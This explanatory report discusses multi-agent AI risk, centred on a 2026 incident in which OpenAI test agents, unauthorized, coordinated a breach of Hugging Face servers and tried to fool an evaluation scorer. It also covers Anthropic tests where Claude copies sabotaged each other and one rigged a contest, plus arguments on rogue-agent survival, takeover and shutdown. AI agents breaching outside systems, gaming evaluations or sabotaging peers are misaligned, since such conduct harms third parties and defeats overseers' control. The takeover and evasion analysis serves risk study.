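In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it or to work together. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization. The attack is the best evidence so far of what many agents can do that one can't, although these agents were not weak and didn't have to keep themselves running.

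The fullest account of the agents' behaviour comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators had to use AI to read them, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information. One commenter on the report called these terms extremely restrictive.

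### Impossible tasks and an imagined scorer

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't let anyone reach the code. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing time to run for days. It meant to isolate them from each other and the Internet, but the isolation failed.

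On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for ideas where other agents could read it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents worked out how to calculate the secret code for any task without breaking into anything, which took them less than four hours according to a short summary of the investigation (Greenblatt, 2026). But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

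The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and roughly 30% were looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions. Neither goal involved harming Hugging Face or gaining power for its own sake. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

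The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but they rarely stopped. One refused to take part. Another reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human.

### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and it became the main early coordinator. It issued hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients passed parts of the work on. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that began with this coordinator.

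Agents formed teams, named an owner for shared files, and posted words such as HOLD and VETO to stop each other from acting, with mixed results. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found its work overwritten despite a HOLD. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had published keys for this by the end of the day.

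Useful discoveries spread quickly among the agents. On 10 July, one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. By the afternoon, the agents could run their own commands on the servers, and coordinators were assigning newcomers to different parts of the attack. OpenAI reports that the agents went from this first foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

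### Experiments that one agent could not run

An agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it could not see how the scorer treated it. Agents near the end of their budgets used the board to try to get information about the scoring to the others after they had stopped. Most attempts failed, but one revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

Other experiments were likely to ruin the volunteer's own task. Recruiters looked for agents with little to lose and sometimes pressured them. One reluctant agent, whose own chances were already poor, read that its experiment could save hundreds of others, and apparently agreed. Another tried a method that might crash it, promised to report back and was not heard from again. Within about ten minutes, others were warning the whole board not to repeat the test, which a lone agent could not have learned from because the test would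 have ended it.

Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones. They did not run lone agents to test this, and they found it hard to tell how much of the coordination was helpful or distracting. By 13 July, the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

### The end of the attack, and what remained

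At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process shut them down. The eleven agents they identified as the attack's most important coordinators were all gone by early that morning, and activity fell sharply. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Some noticed that their credentials no longer worked and simply waited.

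According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems, and began shutting down the evaluation. By 25 July, it had stopped all use of the main model involved.

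The agents were therefore easy to remove once OpenAI knew about them, but their methods outlasted them. OpenAI had already wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and new agents built another within two days. The new agents' model had been in training while earlier agents were leaving each other messages, and OpenAI found that the training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication. The material that agents left behind was also enough for others to start again, as Emotet's source code had been. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found some of this material and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems.

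### Agents that did not have to support themselves

The agents in this attack were very different from those in the takeover scenario. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading commercial model. The rest ran on an internal research model of comparable size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards it uses for its customers.

OpenAI started every agent and supplied the chips, so the agents had no need to copy their weights, earn money or hide their electricity use from a computer's owner. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model access just to analyse the records, which gives some idea of what agents would have to pay for activity on this scale. That sum is about a month of the income that British police traced to Emotet. A population of weak, self-copying agents would be less capable than OpenAI's and would also have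 to spend much of its effort on keeping itself running.

### A thousand attempts at a fifty-step plan

The earlier fraud example showed how repeated attempts can make up for a low chance of success. The same reasoning can apply to a plan with many steps. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and an agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right. It completes the whole plan with a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If 1,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

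1 − (1 − 0.9^50)^1000 ≈ 99%.

A single agent would have to be about 99.99% reliable at every step to do as well. So a thousand mediocre agents can match one excellent agent if their failures are independent and have no consequences for them, and if no step is too hard for all of them.

#### When the copies make the same mistake

Suppose that on some of the 50 steps, the copies either all succeed or all fail. Each step still has a 90% chance of success, but adding copies no longer helps with those steps.

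| Steps on which all copies succeed or fail together | Chance that at least one of 1,000 completes the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

The agents at OpenAI made a mistake of this kind. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI wasn't checking transcripts, so any agent could have passed by submitting the code that the group had calculated on the first night. Agents spread the mistake on the message board by telling newcomers about the strict scorer and warning them not to look at the calculated codes. The mistake was hard to correct because an agent that submitted its answer was no longer there to say whether it had passed.

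Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives other examples of copies thinking alike. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another test, groups of four had to make a decision that depended on facts that only one member had. Groups running on Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

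#### When failures warn the defender

Suppose the agents try the 50-step plan one after another, and each failure has a 1% chance of alerting a defender who then permanently blocks the plan. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and d is the chance that a failure alerts the defender, the probability that the agents succeed before the plan is blocked is p/(p + (1 − p)d). This is about 34%, however many agents there are, and it falls to 5% if d is 10%. Starting all the attempts at once would give the defender less time to react, but a thousand simultaneous attempts would also be much easier to detect.

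OpenAI noticed the agents because there were so many of them. On 4 July, before the attack, their traffic overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI investigated and, as a result, revoked their access and paused some evaluations. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

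But an alert helps only if the defender responds effectively, so the calculation should use the chance that a failure leads to an effective response. That may be much lower than the chance that it sets off an alert. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert on 27 June and decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. After the outage, they resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs.

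An early failure can also be a warning to people who were not its target. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot, though possibly the last one.

#### When one step is too hard for everyone

If one step is impossible for every agent, the plan will fail however many agents try it. A very hard step has almost the same effect. If one of the 50 steps succeeds once in a million tries, the chance that any of the 1,000 agents completes the plan falls from 99% to about 0.0006%.

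One of the group's largest projects seems to have failed this way. The agents built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, but they never found a way to make the evaluation use them. The main early coordinator sent agents to check whether Hugging Face's systems could supply the missing step, and they found no connection. Having many searchers helps find something that exists, such as a forgotten password, but it doesn't help when there is no route to find.

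### What sharing adds

In the calculation above, every agent starts from the beginning and a single mistake ends its attempt. Completing the plan then takes an average of about 1,930 tries at individual steps. If the agents can save each success and retry only the step that failed, they need about 56 tries (50/0.9). But one agent that saved its own progress could do just as well, so this advantage comes from being able to retry only the failed step, not from the number of agents.

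Having many agents helps most when a discovery is rare and easy to share. Once one agent finds a working password, all of them can use it. This happened twice in the Hugging Face attack, with the credentials and with the first way into the servers. The fatal experiments were similar, since one agent was lost and the rest learned the result.

Anthropic tried to measure the benefit of sharing by giving 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents a common forum and asking them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million. Agents working without contact found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3 per million. However, Anthropic had told these separate agents to search only the core of each project, and about half of the group's finds were elsewhere. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable when it counts only flaws in the core.

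The choice of model seems to have made a bigger difference. A group of Claude Opus 4.8 agents arranged the same way found only 41 flaws, though the two groups may not have used the same number of tokens.

### Claude agents that sabotaged one another

Sharing requires agents that are inclined to help each other. Anthropic tested what happens when agents' instructions conflict. It told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. Each copy had its own machine, the program was on a fourth, and the copies started with no information about each other. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

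With every model, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to fight. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down the others' work, and disguised malicious code as somebody else's. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating. Some runs ended when one copy locked the others out, and others ended when all but one gave up.

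The models differed greatly in how they settled the conflict. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, which often involved cleaning up the malicious code, apologising and asking a human to decide. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. But Mythos-class agents often locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater ability didn't simply make the agents more peaceful.

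In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest to see which version of the program ran best. The copy assigned to the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other copies abandoned their own instructions.

### Would copies act as one group?

In both cases most or all of the agents were copies of one model, yet they cooperated at OpenAI and fought at Anthropic. The obvious difference is that a way to fool the scorer would have helped every OpenAI agent with an impossible task, whereas only one of Anthropic's three agents could carry out its instructions. Agents with identical weights can have different goals because each also acts on its instructions and on what has happened to it so far.

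Self-interest doesn't explain everything the agents at OpenAI did. Some gave up their own remaining chances in order to help the others, and Wijk and colleagues noticed none that tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing. Training may explain part of this, since OpenAI had rewarded its models for working together, so agents built on another model might be less generous.

A shared goal isn't always enough either. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line program that translates code for computers to run, for $20,000. But when Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game, all the games were bad. Agents running on the two oldest models produced hundreds of conflicting changes that nobody combined. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by each keeping to their own files,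 and only Sonnet 5 agents combined their work well while sharing files.

Rogue agents would face both kinds of situation. A way round a new defence is useful to every copy and easy to share. A hijacked chip or a stolen bank account can support only a few copies, and the rest would have a reason to take it from them, as rival botnet operators took each other's devices. Agents with different instructions and memories would have more to fight about. A truce might stop them sabotaging each other, but a campaign against human opponents would also need a common plan and agents willing to follow it even when it left them worse off. They would then have to turn their coordination into control over society.

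Defenders could also use a shared channel against the agents, as police did with Emotet's updates. For most of the attack on Hugging Face, anyone who could post on the board could do so under any agent's name. A defender who had found the board could have posted false assignments or a HOLD. Signed messages made this harder, but at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

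Weaker models may be especially vulnerable to such tricks. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when that source lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

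## The dispute over whether a surviving population leads to takeover

No population of rogue agents has gained control over people, so the dispute about conversion, the last of the four conditions, is mostly based on argument. Some people expect evolution to push any population that survives long enough towards taking over. Others think the survivors would improve by installing better models, or would gain power over people by threatening them, hiring them or becoming something they depend on. Critics reply that all of these routes require something besides survival, and that the AI systems people deploy on purpose are more dangerous than rogue agents.

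### Natural selection

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gives the fullest version of the evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, a lion that kills a rival's cubs has more cubs of its own, and it doesn't need to understand why.

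Hendrycks uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Wherever all three hold, natural selection takes place, in software as well as in animals:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention, or inheritance: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

His main example is an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". It can do everything a strictly law-abiding agent can do, and it can also break the law for profit when it expects to get away with it. If it earns more, companies will copy it. They will also hand over more and more decisions to such agents, because companies that refuse will lose to those that don't.

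Hendrycks is mainly concerned with AI systems that companies and armies use, and that eventually become more intelligent than people. In 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, applied the argument to escaped agents. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, he wrote that once people can't get rid of an agent, selection should push it "toward a full takeover eventually". This is the version that matters for weak agents, because it requires only that they survive for long enough.

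#### Dogs, browsers and feral machines

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, accepts that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but denies that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, but breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, so selection has made many breeds meek and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far AI companies decide which models get successors.

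Hendrycks's own example of Chrome displacing Internet Explorer, which had become slow and insecure, fits this objection. Users did the selecting, and browsers got better at serving them. Boudry and Friederich add that flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers and regulators demanded it. They don't claim that control over breeding guarantees safety, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

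However, the domestication objection does not apply to rogue replicators, because nobody controls their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich recognise this, comparing AI systems that copy themselves without supervision to domestic animals that have gone feral. They agree that superintelligent systems competing in this way would be a grave danger. The case against takeover by rogue replicators therefore has to rest on something other than domestication.

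#### Identical copies cannot evolve

A formula called the Price equation shows why variation matters so much. Let z be some trait, such as how well an agent hides, and let w be the number of copies that an agent leaves. If copies inherit the trait exactly, its average value changes in each generation by

Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of copies and Cov(w, z) measures how far agents with more of the trait leave more copies. If all the agents hide equally well, the covariance is zero. Defenders could then delete 99% of them and the survivors would be no better at hiding than the rest had been. Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as only a marginal case of Darwinian evolution for this reason. Conficker made copies for years after its author abandoned it, and never improved.

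AI agents could vary more than that. Their weights are identical, but copies can inherit different notes, instructions and program code. If 1% of the agents have a habit that lets them leave 20% more copies each month than the others, they will become the majority in about two years (1.2^25 ≈ 95). If the habit brings only 1% more copies, it will take 38 years. Hendrycks expects AI generations to pass in minutes, which would make these times far shorter, but Anthropic's estimates for household devices were in days per copy.

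Boudry and Friederich argue that selection would no longer be blind if intelligent agents directed their own evolution, so the usual reason to expect selfishness wouldn't apply. This is only partly reassuring, because agents that deliberately made themselves better at spreading would be dangerous even if selection weren't blind.

#### Selection for copies or for power

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies, which may have little to do with gaining power. Rats have lived off human cities for centuries, and some have evolved resistance to poison without evolving any tendency to take control of the cities. Agents under constant attack might likewise evolve to be quieter, smaller and harder to find.

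A takeover plan also uses resources long before it brings any benefit. Suppose one lineage of agents spends part of its income on such a plan, and so leaves 10% fewer copies each month than lineages that spend everything on growth. If they all started at the same size, after two years it would be about 8% as large as each of the others (0.9^24 ≈ 0.08). Agents that pursue takeover would therefore tend to disappear before their plan could benefit them.

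The best reply is that agents could gain power through small steps that each bring an immediate benefit. For example, an agent that captures a better machine or bribes a bank employee can make more copies straight away. Many such steps might add up to a good deal of control without any agent having planned it, and could produce something like a very successful criminal underworld. But to defy a government openly, the agents would have to accept heavy losses first and would benefit only if they won. Selection is bad at producing behavior that harms the agents until it succeeds, so some agent would have to plan the defiance.

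### Waiting for better models

A population of agents can improve by downloading a better model, so it doesn't have to evolve. A common objection to the takeover scenario is that escaped agents could never keep up with the research of leading AI companies. But they wouldn't have to do that research if they only needed to survive until someone published the weights of a stronger model.

They would not have to wait long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, so the gap was not closing, though the change is small.

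The lag is longer for some of the abilities that rogue agents need most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from 16 October 2026 that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Agents on cheap hardware such as television boxes would be further behind, because they couldn't run a model as large as GLM-5.2 and would have to wait for a small model that matched the large ones.

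The lag helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. A software company with a stronger model can look for flaws before the agents' model can find them, but owners still have to install the repairs. Many Windows users were slow to install the repair against Conficker, and owners who have forgotten about a device may leave it unrepaired for years.

Switching to a new model would be risky for the agents too. The new model may refuse to continue the old one's work, or follow the same instructions towards a different goal. Agents that cared about their goals would have to check the intentions of a model more capable than themselves, and AI companies haven't fully solved that problem for their own models. Agents that didn't check would keep their machines but might stop pursuing the goals that had made them dangerous.

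#### What a head start is worth

Anyone can install a new open-weight model and start another population, so a surviving population matters only for what it has collected. This might include money, hidden machines, stolen passwords, useful notes and people who work for it.

If models improve quickly, this advantage may be small. Suppose a population earns $1.10 for each dollar it spends on chips and reinvests everything monthly. In two years it grows about tenfold. A new model then allows any agent to double its money every month. A newcomer that starts where the old population started will grow tenfold in a little over three months, so surviving for two years has put the old population only that far ahead.

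The advantage is larger if the survivors have something newcomers can't quickly get, such as a trusted identity with a long history or access to a network whose owner has since repaired the flaw that let them in. Either may be more useful than any number of rented chips. This is a good reason not to neglect small populations, but it applies only if the agents acquired such things while they were weak.

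#### Is this still takeover without superintelligence?

If the agents take over only after installing a superintelligent model, they have only helped a superintelligence take over, as they would have by training a stronger successor. By Epoch's estimate, a closed model of similar ability would already have existed for about four months, giving people either a very powerful defender or a much more urgent problem than the weak agents.

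The claim could still hold if a population moved from weak models to ones that match the best human professionals, without reaching superintelligence, and then won through numbers and persistence. These agents would no longer be weak, but this is probably the most serious version of the threat. The defenders would have somewhat better models, but the agents would have had years to prepare. We can't predict the winner from the lag alone, because the outcome would also depend on computing power, access to institutions and how seriously people took the threat.

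### Ways to gain a hold over people

Better models would still need a way to make people obey. The proposed ways are extortion, weapons, human helpers and dependence. Having many agents helps with all four at first but later hinders some of them.

#### Extortion

Agents that want lasting control need people to keep obeying, unlike a criminal who locks up a hospital's data and needs to be paid only once. The agents must therefore be able to repeat the harm, and also to hold back when people comply. A loose population is bad at holding back: if 100 independent agents each have a 99% chance of honouring a bargain, the chance that all of them honour it is about 37%. With 1,000 agents, it is less than 0.01%.

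A government has little reason to give in if doing so won't make it safe, and would do better to spend its money on repairs. To offer safety credibly, the agents would need leaders who could restrain the rest. Defenders could then try to find and capture those leaders, as they did with Emotet's servers. Extortion for money mostly avoids this problem because each victim can make a separate deal with one group of agents.

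#### Weapons of mass destruction

Even a small group of agents could make a terrible threat if it had a weapon that could kill millions of people. Making one would take expertise, materials and people to handle them, so having many agents would not be enough alone. The agents would also depend on the people they were threatening.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, describes the kind of AI that might threaten humanity's existence. It is closely integrated with important digital and physical systems, can survive without human maintainers, and has goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale. Weak agents on hijacked or rented machines could not survive without human maintainers, because they would soon stop if the people who run power stations died or fled.

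This doesn't make the threat empty, because an agent might not understand its own dependence or might not care. But an agent that killed its maintainers would cause a catastrophe without gaining lasting control. A commenter on Segerie's post argued that replicating agents would lead to an overall loss of control only in a world full of robots. The commenter expected that in today's world they would cause a disaster for the Internet, perhaps comparable to a major solar flare. Banks and encryption might fail, and people might value old computers that had been offline since before the outbreak.

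#### Hired and persuaded people

Agents without robots could pay people to do physical work, and many of those people might never learn who had hired them. The agents could replace anyone who stopped doing deliveries or simple errands.

Each secret helper adds a risk of discovery. If 100 accomplices each have a 2% chance of being caught or informing the police in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. The agents could limit the damage by keeping their helpers from knowing about one another. But to control a country, the agents would need military officers, officials and engineers who knew enough to give useful orders. Such people are few and have a lot to lose, and a clumsy approach to one could alert the others.

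Believers might be more reliable helpers than employees. Someone who thought an agent was a persecuted being or a source of wisdom might hide copies of it at home and refuse payment. Weak agents can try the same appeal on millions of people and keep the few who respond. Such a following could make the agents politically difficult to remove, though it would be far from a majority or an army.

#### Dependence

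Hendrycks suggests that especially capable agents would make themselves difficult to switch off by becoming part of power grids, financial systems and people's private lives. This seems the most promising route to lasting control, because people would protect the agents out of self-interest. It also wouldn't require an attack that would make people look for the agents.

Utility companies don't usually let strangers run their control rooms. The AI systems most likely to get that kind of control are ones that companies have bought and tested. A rogue agent renting servers under a false name would have to pass as one of these systems or persuade one already in place to cooperate.

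People can also depend on agents without being controlled by them. A city depends on its water company but can replace the managers if they make political demands. Agents could exploit people's dependence only if they could coordinate a refusal to work, and only until people found a substitute. That could take a week if another company's AI could do the work, or years if people had dismissed the workers who knew the old methods.

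### A fictional takeover, step by step

Participants in the eighth AI Safety Camp, a research programme, wrote a story that combines several of these routes. In it, a small group of open-source developers builds an agent that can rewrite its own code. They forbid it to run more than one copy of itself, but it treats the rule as a fault and finds a way round it. By the time a developer turns off the server, copies are running elsewhere.

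Detectors and stricter filters remove most of the copies, but the ones the detectors miss survive. Some of the survivors persuade people to let them onto their computers. As the agents fight each other for computing power, online services fail, factories close and cities lose electricity. One agent then offers to end the crisis. Desperate people follow its orders, the economy recovers, and the agent ends up controlling most technical infrastructure.

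Numbers contribute much more to the early steps than to the later ones:

| Step in the story | What it needs besides numbers |
|---|---|
| Some copies survive the first clean-up | A few differences between copies |
| Copies persuade people to host them | Ordinary persuasion, repeated many times |
| Agents become much better than the models they started with | A method of self-improvement that keeps working |
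| One agent defeats or outlasts its rivals | Better strategy than agents with similar tools |
| The winner restores electricity, trade and finance | Expertise in many industries, and people who follow its orders |
| It keeps control after the recovery | Good judgement of its opponents, and no stronger AI on their side |

The story's writers call their assumptions about self-improvement speculative and say the process might fail in reality. They also assume that no leading company builds an AI with broad human-level ability first, because such an AI would probably stop the agent to protect its own plans. This assumption leaves defenders without the stronger models they would otherwise have.

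The story shows why a crisis alone isn't enough for a takeover. The agents cause the collapse through their numbers, but the resulting blackouts also reduce their computing power. Control passes to a single agent because it can do something that governments and companies can't. By the end, it is altering AI models in ways that people don't understand and helping to develop cures for diseases, so it is hard to call it weak. The takeover still depends on an agent that has become very smart, although the story does show how AI could be dangerous without being smart. One reader, who had always assumed that an AI had to be smart to be dangerous, commented that the story offered a concrete alternative.

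### The 2024 exchange over fugitive agents

Segerie's post and the replies to it contain most of the arguments people still use about ARA. Like METR's researchers, Segerie starts with agents that earn more than their chips cost and spend the surplus on more copies. He expects the population to level off eventually, but thinks it could persist like an endemic virus.

Segerie thought the serious danger would begin when agents could also hide and resist shutdown. People would be unable to delete the model because others would have copies, and an agent could lie dormant on somebody's computer. A single surviving copy could spread again. Switching off the Internet would eventually starve cities, which depend on it for deliveries. He gave a 60% chance that such agents would start a gradual, irreversible loss of control. He didn't expect the first of them to kill everyone, but he found the next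 generation terrifying and called for a treaty to stop such systems from spreading.

Most of his argument concerns persistence, and the history of botnets makes that part believable. He argues that persistence would lead to loss of control mainly through natural selection, so the doubts about variation and about selection for power also apply to the 60% figure. Nobody can delete Mirai's source code from the Internet either, and people have used it to build new botnets for ten years, but none has led to a takeover.

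#### The costs of living as a fugitive

One commenter thought ARA was "just not a very compelling threat model" because fugitive agents would live at the edges of society and constantly have to evade attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading companies with far less computing power. If they spent a lot of money, they would have to deceive the police and anyone else who took an interest.

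An agent that used half its tokens to stay hidden would have to earn twice as much with each remaining token as a legal competitor to pay the same rent. The commenter thought that a superintelligence could manage all this, but that agents of roughly human ability were less dangerous than AI systems that subverted important institutions from within.

Others questioned whether people would hunt the agents down. One estimated a roughly 60% chance that humanity would find and shut down all autonomous AI systems, and saw no argument for a figure above about 70%. People neglected the Conficker worm, which supports this doubt, at least for agents that do little visible harm.

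One reply suggested that escaped agents might have more computing power than the companies because they could steal it, and that if they were good at hacking, they might get more than 90% of the Internet. Later evidence makes this much less likely for weak agents. Anthropic estimated that 2 million hijacked television boxes would provide about as much computing power as 40 data-centre chips. Most of the useful computing power is in data centres, whose owners pay for the electricity and have good reason to notice theft.

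Another suggestion was that the agents could steal the companies' latest models instead of doing their own research. This would let them keep up, but closely guarded weights are among the hardest things for an agent to steal. Waiting a few months for an open-weight model would be much easier.

#### AI systems that people deploy on purpose

The same critic's most important objection is that while fugitives struggle to survive, people will deliberately run millions of competing AI systems, some on very sensitive work such as building better AI. Any of these might be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A misaligned system of this kind would start with the computing power and trust that a fugitive has to steal or earn.

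The July attack on Hugging Face is evidence for this objection, because the agents didn't have to support themselves. A group of equally capable fugitive agents would have had much less time for the attack.

One reply was that this only shows that AI companies might cause a disaster first. That is fair, because a greater danger elsewhere doesn't make escaped agents safe. The two dangers could also combine if a misaligned system inside a company sent copies outside as backups. Those copies could get help from a system that people trusted, but that system would then be doing most of the work that weak agents find difficult.

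#### A test or a threat?

The critic also said that researchers had introduced ARA mainly as a benchmark that was easier to measure than the dangers it roughly tracks. The critic added that Paul Christiano, founder of the research organisation ARC, from which METR grew, had said privately that he regretted how far people were treating ARA as a threat model in its own right. This account is second-hand, but it fits METR's later decision to give replication a lower priority.

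Another participant agreed that ARA was not very compelling on its own but defended it as a safety threshold. This participant argued that a model that can't support itself probably can't do much direct damage, while one that can support itself may need only moderate skill at improving itself or training successors before the situation becomes frightening. The critic answered that this threshold is low, since most people could buy computing power, whereas the more plausible catastrophes require expert or superhuman hacking. On this view, passing an ARA test is little evidence that a model could take over, although failing one is still reassuring.

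The defender was particularly worried that rogue agents would not join in when companies might want to slow down. That possibility is no longer remote, since Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. But agents that rely on new open-weight models would also slow down if nobody published any. To keep improving on their own, they would have to do advanced AI research, which weak agents can't do.

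#### Legal self-copying agents

Another reply was that companies would run self-copying agents before any rogue population could support itself. A company whose agents made money would rent more computing power, let the agents learn from experience and eventually let them set up new copies. People would keep the ability to shut them down.

These legal agents would compete with fugitives for work. As more of them entered the market, the price of AI services would fall towards the cost of computing power. Suppose a legal company gets back $1.02 for every dollar it spends on chips. A fugitive population that earns at the same rate but loses 5% of its income to hiding gets back about 97 cents, so it shrinks. This argument is convincing for honest work but less so for fraud, where legal companies don't compete.

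The commenter still found the prospect alarming, because a company could move towards it gradually without crossing any obvious line. The agents would have legal accounts, customers and a place in the economy. To escape control, they would have to pay, persuade or blackmail the managers. Large numbers alone would not be enough for that, but the agents would start much closer to power than ones running on a hijacked television box.

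### What it would take to remove them

Segerie's claim that nobody could remove a well-adapted population depends on how much people would sacrifice to remove it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes between cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and cases where it would be "impossible". Only the impossible cases are takeovers in the sense used here. But if people never make the sacrifices needed to regain control, the agents could stay as long as they would if removing them were impossible.

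Companies have begun to prepare for smaller incidents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful AI systems run across many machines, so no single switch can shut them down. Companies are therefore trying out layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut down the resources they need. OpenAI wants shutdown procedures for severe problems to run automatically. These measures suit agents on a company's own servers but would do little about copies on machines the company doesn't control.

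For agents that have spread more widely, governments would first have to work out what they were dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents and found that they needed to know who was responsible to shape the international response. Even in the much simpler Hugging Face case, four days passed between the public announcement and OpenAI's discovery that the agents were its own.

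#### Three drastic options

Vermeer examined what the United States could do quickly, alone and with worldwide effect if a rogue AI were about to cause a catastrophe. He considered three extreme measures and excluded local ones, such as cutting power to a data centre.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Vermeer estimates that strongly covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, buildings would protect many machines. A building with metal walls and no windows would reduce the field inside to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres might be similarly well shielded. People would lose electricity and communications they needed for the fight, and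 other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and strike back.

Another option is to shut down the Internet, which would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate. The United States could try to disable the domain name system, part of which Mirai's operators disrupted when they attacked Dyn. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the system's central servers are based there. But other computers keep copies of the address records, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the Internet would be harder because more than a thousand exchange points and some 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of cables could disrupt most, but not all, traffic.

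An Internet shutdown would also interrupt payments, public safety services and the control of essential infrastructure. It would contain the AI but not remove it, so people would then have to find the remaining copies without using the Internet.

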